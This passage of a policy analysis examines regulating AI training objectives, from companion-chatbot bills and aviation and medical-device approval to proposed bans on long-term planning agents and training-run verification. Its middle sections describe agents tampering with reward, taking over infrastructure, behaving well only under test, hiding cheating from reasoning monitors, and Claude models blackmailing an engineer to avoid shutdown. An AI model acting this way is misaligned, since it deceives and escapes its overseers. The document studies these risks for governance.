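A student might use a homework assistant for a few months and then start talking to it about her loneliness every night. Article 10 would probably not apply, because the provider never sought an emotional relationship. Article 8 might apply if the regulator decided that the assistant had begun to provide continuing emotional interaction.

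Singer and Sheehan describe a test for emotional interaction proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar involved in Chinese standards work. The AI would have to meet two of three conditions: it actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". The test would depend on the conversation rather than the product's label, so it could cover a homework assistant in some conversations but not others. It might also require providers to monitor the emotions of users who only wanted help with homework.

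SB 1493, by contrast, was too broad, because it would have covered nearly every chatbot. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) argues that simulating human conversation is the whole point of these products, and that developers cannot train a model to converse naturally without also making it able to act as a companion.

The first objection is convincing, but the second goes too far. In the steering trials, researchers could make a model more or less relationship-seeking, which suggests that developers can partly control this trait while keeping the model conversational. Developers cannot rule out companionship entirely, because some users will grow attached to a polite and patient machine even if its makers didn't intend it.

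National Law Review also points out that the developer of a general model rarely controls how its customers fine-tune it. The word "knowingly" would protect a developer that didn't know what a customer was building, but might not protect one that sold access to a company it knew was making AI girlfriends. That seems a reasonable place to draw the line for civil liability, though perhaps not for a felony.

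A narrower rule could ban one signal, such as session length, from the training of any consumer chatbot. This would avoid disputes over what counts as a companion. But a ban on session length would not have prevented the GPT-4o update, because the signal OpenAI had added was approval ratings. Banning those as well would remove a signal that developers can often use to identify wrong answers.

### Free-speech objections

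In the United States, a company could argue that a rule on training restricts speech, because it limits what a chatbot may say and what users may hear. Courts have not settled the matter. In a Florida case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court declined at an early stage to accept Character.AI's argument that a language model's output was protected speech. The court allowed the claims to proceed under product liability law to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed, as 段 and colleagues explain. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed that reasoning.

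SB 1493 would have been open to this objection because most of its list described kinds of conversation. A state that forbids training a chatbot to offer comfort is choosing which messages people may receive, and courts usually require a very strong justification for that. The justification is more obvious for the items on suicide and homicide, but even those could affect a novelist's writing tool or a model trained to play a villain.

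A ban on rewarding session length would be easier to defend, since it would apply whether a chatbot discussed football or religion. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* gives this distinction some support. The court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, but left open the status of algorithms that respond only to how users behave online. A reward based on whether the user writes back resembles those algorithms. Meta's main reward resembles them less, because its annotators judged the replies themselves, and the company could argue their judgements were editorial choices.

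## Aircraft and medical devices: approval that examines training

A regulator enforcing a rule on companion chatbots has to find out what a company trained its model to do, usually after release. Aviation and medical regulators can ask the company to show them what it trained the model to do, because it needs their approval before it can sell the product. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have both decided what they want to know about training.

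### Learning assurance

Engineers normally trace each safety requirement for aircraft software to the code that implements it, and run tests until they have exercised all of the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains that neither step works for a neural network, because nobody can link a requirement to particular weights and a single test can exercise the whole network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, all work for aerospace companies.

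EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which requires the company to show that it has found and corrected the errors in the training process and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. A concept paper EASA published in March 2024 divides this work into numbered objectives. It is guidance for companies preparing an application, and it covers AI that assists people or works alongside them.

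Suppose a company wants approval for a system that finds the runway in camera images and helps the pilot land. It first defines the conditions in which the model must work, such as the range of heights, distances, light and weather. Then it sets requirements for the data, including accuracy, origin, labelling and how well the images represent those conditions. It should be able to trace every dataset to its source and reproduce each processing step. For safety-related uses, the test data must not include any item used in training.

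EASA suggests checking for gaps by dividing the conditions into cells and counting the examples in each. Five conditions with ten bands each make 100,000 cells. A million images would average ten per cell, but the company might have thousands taken at noon in clear weather and none taken in fog at dusk. EASA accepts that experts will still have to judge completeness case by case.

### Justifying the training objective

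Before training, the company also records its choice of model and learning algorithm, the starting values, the settings, the hardware and software, and the performance it expects. One item on EASA's list concerns the training objective: "cost/loss function selection describing the link to the performance metrics". "Cost function" is another name for a loss function.

The link matters because a model with a lower loss can be more dangerous. Suppose the loss is the average squared error in the runway's position, measured in pixels. One model is always wrong by 1 pixel, so its loss is 1. Another is exactly right in 99 per cent of images and wrong by 9 pixels in the rest, so its loss is 0.01 × 81 = 0.81. Training would favour the second model, even though only the second makes large errors. A company that had to explain how its loss related to the rate of large errors would probably notice this.

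EASA does not forbid any particular loss function, but the company must relate its choice to a measure of performance. This goes further than the EU AI Act's annexes, which ask for a statement of objectives. After training, the company should supply curves showing how the loss and the errors changed, along with evidence that it can reproduce the training. It should also analyse how much the result depends on random starting weights or on small changes in the data.

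### Evidence about new data

EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could perform in use than it did in development. The concept paper gives a classical version:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

G is the gap between the two error rates, n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the type of model, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If d is one million, n is ten million and δ is 1 per cent, the bound is about 55 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take roughly 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to use for large models without an unreasonable amount of data.

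A company can get a much tighter bound from separate test data. With 100,000 independent test images, a standard statistical result (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true error rate within about half a percentage point of the measured one, with 99 per cent confidence. This works only if the company has not used those images to improve the model. EASA warns that a company may need a new test set if it returns to training after a disappointing test.

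Half a point is still far too imprecise for the worst failures. The usual target for a failure that could destroy a large airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. A company would need about three billion hours without such a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept machine learning in components at the two highest levels of criticality, because experience is limited and there are no accepted methods of assurance. The 2024 paper also rules out systems that keep learning in use.

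### Should the regulator examine training or the finished model?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes meets the existing rules. Collins described its training data and process and supplied test results. The risk was low because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

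According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that a draft international standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the deployed system. The FAA prefers evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. EASA (2026) holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

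For common conditions, the FAA seems to have the better argument, since a good test measures performance directly. Training records are more useful for rare conditions. If the runway company drew its training and test images from the same flights, both sets might lack images of fog at dusk. The test score would not show the gap, but an inspector who could see how the company collected the images might find it.

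EASA's approach is not yet binding law, though the agency can apply it to individual projects through special conditions. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to adapt the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10 on data, to aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

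In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Consultation on the draft ended on 12 August. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, justifying the reward would be the equivalent of justifying the loss.

### What the FDA asks about training data

In January 2025, the FDA set out its expectations for AI-enabled medical devices in the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026. FDA guidance consists of recommendations, so a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

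The FDA asks where the training and test data came from, how much there is, how the company cleaned and labelled it, and how well it represents the intended patients. For software that reads scans, the company should explain who decided the correct answer for each scan. It should also show that it kept the test data separate. Under the draft, the company also describes how it trained the model, including the loss function. The FDA can therefore examine the training objective but, like EASA, does not prohibit any particular objective.

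Many of these subjects also appear in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to many AI medical devices from August 2028. The FDA, however, calls validation data "tuning" data because "validation" has its own meaning in US device law, as Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* points out.

### Approving retraining in advance

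A company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again. This discourages retraining, even when new data would improve the model. Under US law, the FDA can now authorise planned changes in advance, as part of the device's original approval or a later one. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same three parts:

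- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The FDA recommends that the plan cover a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The plan should state how often updates will happen, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

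Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. It trained the first version on scans from three hospitals and wants to retrain it every year on scans from new ones. Scans from more hospitals should help, but they can also introduce misleading patterns. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that neural networks could identify a chest X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can learn to associate that hospital's images with disease, whatever the lungs look like.

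The company might propose that a retrained model must detect at least 87 per cent of collapsed lungs, even at the lower end of its 95 per cent margin of error, with a similar limit on false alarms. If the model finds 455 of 500 cases, its detection rate is 91 per cent with a margin of 2.5 points, so the lower end is 88.5 per cent and the model passes. If it finds 91 of 100 cases, the rate is the same but the margin is 5.6 points, so the lower end is 85.4 per cent and the model fails. The FDA's guidance sets no single figure for all devices, and the FDA reviews the test that the company proposes.

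With this plan in place, the rules would apply roughly as follows:

| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Retrain on adult X-rays from new hospitals | Follow the plan and record the results, with no new application |
| Accept images from another make of X-ray machine | The same, if the plan lists this change |
| Release a retrained model after replacing the agreed test with an easier one | Probably apply again before release |
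| Extend the software to children | Apply again, because the original approval covers adults |
| Detect lung cancer as well | Apply again, because the purpose has changed |

If the retrained model fails, the company can keep selling the old version. Releasing the new one anyway departs from the plan, which generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded". The FDA can then have devices seized or seek a court order.

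The company runs the tests itself and keeps the records, so the plan's safeguards depend partly on its honesty. Repeated attempts are a subtler problem. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company trains ten such models and their test results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

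Changes could also accumulate over several years, and the law limits how competitors can rely on them. Many companies obtain clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. If that older device has a change control plan, they must compare theirs with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a competitor could base its application on a retrained model that the FDA had never reviewed directly. Once the FDA has cleared the updated device in a later application, competitors can use it for comparison.

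### What the public can find out

FDA reviewers see a confidential application, while doctors and patients see a public summary. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public documents for 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale, and the average score was 3.3. Fewer than one in ten disclosed the source of the training data, and fewer than one in ten disclosed its size.

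Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined documents for 692 devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023. Only 3.6 per cent reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6 per cent did not report their ages. Those figures mostly describe the people on whom companies tested the devices, who may differ from the people in the training data.

Both studies relied on public documents, so neither shows that the FDA lacked this information. But a rural hospital deciding whether to buy the lung software often could not tell whether the model had been trained on data from patients like its own. The FDA's 2025 draft includes an example model card (a short standard description of a model) and shows how a company could put one in its public summary. The agency also recommends that companies publish the planned changes, test methods and required performance from their change control plans,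 except for trade secrets.

### Why this is harder for general-purpose models

The lung software has one purpose, so a reviewer can ask whether its data covers the relevant patients and machines. No one could draw up a similar list for a chatbot that writes code, discusses divorce and explains tax forms. A change control plan for the chatbot would also lose its main limit, which is the approved purpose. The FDA can require a new application before a retrained lung model is used to detect cancer, but almost nothing would fall outside the purpose of answering any question.

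Approval also depends on being able to measure errors. Experts can usually agree whether a lung has collapsed, and a later scan may resolve any doubt. General-purpose models have measurable error rates on some tasks, such as mathematics and programming, but there is no agreed correct reply to someone who is lonely. A company could state the loss or reward it used for such conversations, but it would struggle to link that to a performance measure that a regulator accepted.

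Keeping the model fixed would be easier. A provider could freeze the weights of an approved version and apply again before changing them, or use a change control plan. But leading developers release new models every few months, so a slow review might finish after the model was out of date. Even with frozen weights, the product's behavior could change if it could search the web or retain information from earlier conversations.

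Examining the training would also cost much more for a large language model. The runway company can trace its images and repeat its training, but repeating a large language model's pre-training would be far too expensive. In 2025, the FDA asked for comments on whether its draft guidance dealt adequately with generative AI, according to Jama Software's *FDA Issues Comprehensive Draft Guidance for Developers of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

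A regulator could approve only a narrow product built on the general model, such as software that drafts chest X-ray reports. The company could freeze the version, test it on reports that radiologists had checked, and describe any fine-tuning it had done. The product would again have a defined purpose and measurable errors, but neither the company nor the regulator would know much about the pre-training data. The regulator would therefore have to rely mainly on tests of the finished product, as the FAA prefers, and those tests could miss rare errors. The approval would not cover other uses of the same model, such as in a companion app.

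## Proposals to ban certain training objectives for advanced agents

Some researchers think that testing the most capable AI agents, which act towards a goal with little supervision, would be dangerous and that such agents would pass anyway. By contrast, a regulator can safely test software that reads X-rays, even if the software fails. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that governments should forbid developers to build some of these highly capable agents. The five researchers include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in the field.

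### Long-term planning agents

The proposal concerns long-term planning agents, meaning algorithms designed to produce plans and to favor those they predict will better serve a given goal over a long period. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, Cohen called reinforcement learning over long periods the central example in current research.

Suppose a company trains an agent to run an online shop. The agent sets prices, orders stock and writes advertisements, and each day it receives a reward based on the profit shown in the accounts. A number called the discount factor determines how much later rewards count:

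$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward after t steps, γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, and V is the total that the agent is trained to increase. Suppose each step is one day, and the agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after 20 days. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9^20, or about 0.24, so the agent should take the 1. If γ is 0.999, the later reward is worth about 1.96, so it should wait. The agent gains from waiting for a doubled reward only if the wait is at most six days with the lower factor, or almost two years with the higher one.

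### Why an agent might take control of its reward

Cohen had earlier set out the danger with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Their conclusion applies only to agents that meet certain conditions:

1. The agent can form and check hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can.
2. It acts rationally when it is uncertain, and gathers information when the information is worth the cost.
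3. It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward would earn it more.
4. It can experiment with that source cheaply.
5. Some course of action would let it take control and keep it.

The shop agent has learned that high profits in the accounts bring high rewards. This could be because the company rewards actual profit, or because it rewards whatever figure the accounting software reports. The agent can test which is true by altering one entry. If its reward rises, it can get more reward by editing the accounts than by selling shoes.

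After that, the main threat to the agent's reward is that somebody will correct the accounts or switch the agent off. The agent can always reduce this risk a little further by using more resources, but never to zero. Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would therefore probably take over human infrastructure if it could, and that human extinction would be a likely side effect.

The discount factor makes a large difference to this argument. Suppose honest work earns the shop agent 0.5 a day. It could instead spend 50 days on preparations that earn nothing, and then receive the maximum reward of 1 a day for ever. The two strategies have these values:

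| Strategy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 5 | 500 |
| Taking control | 0.05 | 951 |

Only the agent with the long horizon gains from taking control, but a short horizon is not a complete safeguard. If preparations took five days, taking control would be worth 5.9 even with a discount factor of 0.9.

The most disputed step is the assumption that a trained agent tries to maximise its reward. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned reward, but Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained this way need not pursue reward itself. The shop agent might just learn good sales habits. Cohen answers that an agent that considers many possibilities for what brings reward will earn more of it in a complicated world, so better training methods should tend to produce such agents. This seems plausible for very capable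 agents, but it is a prediction about systems that nobody has yet been able to study.

### Why tests might not reveal the danger

Testing whether an agent would escape human control requires giving it a chance to escape. The agent may succeed if the chance is real, and a capable agent may recognise a fake one and behave well until the company releases it. Cohen expects that tricking agents could work for years, with hundreds of papers reporting reassuring results, and then fail on the first agents that can tell they are in a test. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, adds that an agent could behave harmlessly until a date it had chosen, or wait for moments when its supervisors were inattentive.

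In the shop example, a good test result might prove little. Suppose the long-horizon agent would be switched off after a failed attempt to take control and would earn nothing more. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the agent believes its chance of success is above 500/951, or about 53 per cent. If it suspects a test, it will behave well, and the tester learns only that it was not confident enough of success. The same suspicion might keep it behaving well for some time after release, but nobody could say how long.

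Even if this argument is right, tests can still be useful for today's agents. A test that catches a weaker agent misbehaving is good evidence against that agent. But a clean result is hard to trust if the agent is clever enough to fake one.

### What the ban would cover

Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because they don't trust tests to show whether such an agent is dangerous. A regulator would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer had trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. The regulator would not have to show that it did.

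The proposal also calls for strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, such as chips and large pre-trained models. Enforcement would require some way to monitor chips. Pre-trained models matter because anyone who has one can skip the most expensive part of training.

This is a design rule because it forbids building a type of system, but it includes an objective rule because the type depends partly on the goal the system is built to pursue. The word "designed" in the definition also raises the same problem as in the chatbot laws, which is how to prove what a developer intended. A company could say that it designed a general assistant and that long-term planning emerged unexpectedly.

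Cohen wants governments to relax the ban once scientists can verify that an advanced planner is safe. He accepts that until then it would stop some harmless systems, including some long-term planners that he thinks would be "not only benign but magnificent". People who find the takeover argument convincing will consider this loss small compared with the danger. Those who doubt that all five conditions will hold at the same time will see a ban on useful agents, such as one that could plan years of medical research, to guard against a speculative danger.

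### Could a law limit an agent's horizon?

The simplest rule on training objectives would cap the discount factor, which an inspector could look up in the training settings. But the same cap would affect agents very differently depending on how often they act. At a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 63 per cent less than an immediate one. Those 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes for an agent that acts every second and nearly three years for one that acts once a day.

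The cap would also fit language models badly. Developers usually give each complete answer a single score, as in the expected-reward formula, which has no discount factor. The first word of the answer then counts as much as the last, as if γ were 1. A cap of 0.99 would either not apply to this training or forbid it, even for a maths problem that the model finishes in a minute.

A ban on all reinforcement learning would go much too far, because the method is now a standard part of training leading models and can make them safer, as it did with Olmo. Cohen himself described the chatbots of 2024 as technically reinforcement learners whose abilities came mainly from imitating human text. He considers imitation much safer, because a system that imitates people well will act about as competently as they do. Developers have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning, which weakens that reassurance.

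A rule based on time would be more workable. It could ban rewards that depend on anything that happens more than a day after the agent's action. A company could still score a program at the end of an afternoon's work, but it could not reward the shop agent for annual profit. An inspector would read the reward code and compare the dates of actions and rewards.

Companies could get around such a ban in at least three ways. The shop's owner could train a second model to predict next year's profit and use the prediction as a daily reward, much as Chai Research's scorer predicted whether a user would write back. The company could also link short tasks by letting the agent carry notes from one to the next. Or it could leave the training unchanged and add a program that searches through possible plans while a language model judges each step. Osogami describes several controllers of this kind.

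The *Science* definition could cover all of these, because it depends on how a system chooses between plans. But it is much vaguer than a time limit, and an inspector would have to examine the whole product as well as its training.

Cohen has also designed an agent whose surroundings limit it to a short horizon. It works with one person in a sealed room and receives reward only for the current session. When the person presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect the agent's reward. The agent could still give valuable advice, but it could not deal constantly with customers and suppliers, so it would be no use to a shop owner who needs that.

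### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, agrees that nobody should develop long-term planning agents. His disagreement is about how to identify the dangerous ones. The only specific measure he finds in the *Science* proposal is the computing power used in training, which a common rule of thumb estimates as:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10^25 operations. For Olmo 3's main training stage, it gives about 1.1 × 10^24.

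An agent can gain much of its reasoning ability after training, by using more computing power on each task, and a threshold based on computing power used in training would not count this. A threshold for use would be hard to define, because many copies of an agent can work on the same problem, and an agent can store the results of one session for the next.

Osogami would instead limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to T−1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take T actions. Because this rule restricts behaviour, developers could train for any objective, and a regulator would need logs of what the agent did.

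The logs would be far easier to check than a company's purpose, but the safety evidence would be hard to collect. As with aircraft failures, testing alone can rule out a rare disaster only after an enormous number of runs without a failure. To show that the risk is below one in a million, the company would need about three million such runs before adding a single action. An agent that planned to misbehave at action 5,000 would also appear safe in tests that stopped at action 4,999.

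The count can also be manipulated, since one action could start a program that sends 10,000 emails. Osogami assumes that people can easily recognise harmful single actions and exclude them when they develop the agent. This assumption is doubtful when the action is running a long piece of code. Human approval between sequences could also become a formality if an employee has to give it hundreds of times a day.

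### A system trained to explain

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also propose an alternative to agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts: one develops theories to explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a price rise would increase a shop's profit, the system might answer "60 per cent", but it would not change the price.

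A Scientist AI's training would reward accurate probabilities and ignore what people did with the answers, so in principle the system would have no reason to interfere with the world. Ordinary pre-training also rewards good predictions, but only of what people write. A Scientist AI would have to distinguish between someone making a claim and the claim being true.

Such a system could also supervise agents. Before the shop agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. The threshold would have to allow for the number of actions. If each carried an independent risk of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful result in 10,000 actions would be:

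$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

A lawmaker could turn the idea into a rule on training objectives by requiring developers to train the largest models only for accurate prediction. That rule would govern how the models are trained but not what people build with them. Anyone could connect the Scientist AI to a short program that repeatedly queried it for the action that would most increase profit and then carried out that action. The combined system would plan for the long term even though nobody had trained it to do so. Companies also want agents because agents can do tasks themselves, so few would choose a system that only gives advice unless the law or their customers required it.

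### Keeping written reasoning informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice a bad plan before the model acts on it. A model rewarded only for its answer has no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning. Rewarding the reasoning as well can make it look better without improving the model's conduct.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. In its reasoning, the model often said openly that it planned to cheat, so another model could catch it. When the researchers penalised such statements during training, the model learned to stop mentioning the plan but continued to cheat.

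In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading AI companies, universities and research institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They asked developers to measure how informative their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They described monitoring a model's reasoning as imperfect and fragile.

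A narrow rule based on the appeal could ban any reward that depends on the text of the reasoning, though the appeal itself did not propose a law. Inspectors could check compliance more easily than with almost any other rule on training objectives, because they would only have to see which text the scoring program receives. The rule would not forbid the shop agent's long-term goal, but it might preserve evidence of the agent's plan for reaching it.

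Indirect pressure would be harder to prevent. A bonus for using fewer words could shorten the reasoning until it no longer explained much, so the rule would have to cover length too. Training that rewards only correct answers might also lead a model to write in shorthand that people can't follow. Some experimental designs replace written reasoning with internal numbers that nobody can read, and only a rule on model design would cover those. The rule would also make it harder for companies that show the reasoning to users to keep it polite, but they could show an edited summary and keep the original for monitoring.

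### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill mainly targets systems' capabilities rather than their training objectives. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would ban any system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Olmo 3 would fall well below that threshold.

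The bill also bans systems that display a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a single listed trait would be enough to make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system. The traits include these:

| Trait | Connection with training |
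|---|---|
| Capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development | The system could design or run the training of other models |
| Capacity to modify its own functions | The system could retrain itself |
| Capacity to deceive humans | None stated, though rewarding approval can encourage deception |
| Capacity to improve the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | None stated, though training data may affect it |
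| Capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers | None stated |

The first two listed traits concern training done by an AI system. None of the five limits the data or objective that a human developer may use. A company could train the shop agent to pursue profits over ten years without breaking this part of the bill, as long as the agent showed none of the listed traits.

The trait about AI research could apply broadly. Other models wrote many of Olmo's fine-tuning answers, and a language model scored its open-ended chat. A court would have to decide whether those models had the capacity to automate AI research or only helped with it. Reason notes that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", so the bill would apparently outlaw systems already in use.

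In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The September bill uses that term once without defining it. A narrower law would have to specify how much of the work people must do. For example, it might let a model write training code but require a person to choose the reward.

The precursor ban depends heavily on testing, because an inspector would usually discover a capacity for deception or hacking by trying to provoke it. If Cohen and colleagues are right, the most dangerous agents would hide these traits. The pause avoids this weakness, since a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. Another part of the bill also avoids it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department's rules would require companies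 to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. Officials could use those plans to ask what a company intended to reward.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason objects that this would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill, promised a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported the bill in a personal capacity, but it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It has not become law.

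Some people who want strict regulation oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sees arguments for a temporary pause, even one lasting years, and supports creating an AI agency, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, but companies elsewhere could continue the banned work until their governments signed them.

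### Does controlling the signal control the result?

Any ban on a training objective assumes that what a developer rewards predictably affects what the model later does. Recent evidence from Anthropic only partly supports this assumption.

Anthropic tested how models behave in fictional workplace dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96 per cent of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the test.

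In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used older Claude models to study which training brings about such a change. Training on cases closely resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the models' behaviour. It worked better to train a model to advise people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. The model only gave advice in these examples, yet its own misconduct in the test fell almost to zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

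Clauday's news summary *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, in one comparison, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent. It also reports that about 3 million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test.

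An inspector could easily have misjudged these datasets, because the larger one addressed the exact misconduct that worried Anthropic and the smaller one was about other people's problems. A legal duty to train against blackmail would have favoured the larger dataset, even though that dataset did less to improve behaviour in other situations.

The same uncertainty affects a time limit on rewards. If what a model learns from giving advice can carry over to its own conduct, habits from short tasks might carry over to long ones. A shop agent rewarded only for results within a single day could still learn to protect its future position, because doing so had helped it within the day. A developer might therefore comply fully with a one-day limit and still produce an agent that planned further ahead.

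Training meant to produce good behaviour does not reliably carry over either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, which showed that some training carries over much better than other training. But even a developer with full access to the data, reward and weights has to run experiments to find out which training carries over.

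Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, and fully explaining their mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. An inspector who wanted to know how far ahead the shop agent was planning would therefore still have to rely mostly on tests of its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues distrust such tests for the most capable agents.

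## Technical methods for checking a training run

National authorities in the EU can demand the datasets behind high-risk systems, and the AI Office can request documents about general-purpose models. Neither power is enough to establish that a dataset produced a particular model. Suppose the companion chatbot company trained on private conversations without its users' consent. It could delete the conversations from the dataset before handing it over, and an inspector who read every line would find nothing wrong. The inspector needs a way to check whether training on that dataset produced the model's weights.

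For a small model, such as one that sorts job applications, a regulator could repeat the whole training run and compare the results. For large models, a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper checks.

### Snapshots, records and a register of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a large language model, proposes a scheme that governments could use to check companies or each other. The scheme covers large training runs on specialised data-centre chips, but not personal computers.

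A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds part of the weights. At random moments, software built into the chip would pause the chip's work, copy those weights to the owner's storage and calculate a hash of them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. An inspector who later reads the hash learns nothing about the weights, but the owner can't credibly claim that the chip held different ones. The timing has to be random because an owner who could predict it could swap in other weights just beforehand.

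The developer also keeps a training record. It contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings (including the loss function and the seed for random numbers), and checkpoints, which are copies of the full weights saved at intervals. The verifier chooses a segment between two checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the later one:

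$$\|W'_{i+k} - W_{i+k}\| < \varepsilon$$

W is the recorded checkpoint after step i+k, W′ is the verifier's own result, and ε is a small tolerance. It is needed because tiny differences between chips prevent two runs from giving exactly the same weights. If the segments pass this check and the record leads to the weights that the chips logged, the verifier can examine the data and settings for violations.

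A developer could still train on chips that nobody knew about. Shavit therefore proposes that an international body track each chip from the factory to its owner and keep a register. This seems feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the register, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner would have to produce a training record to match every hash.

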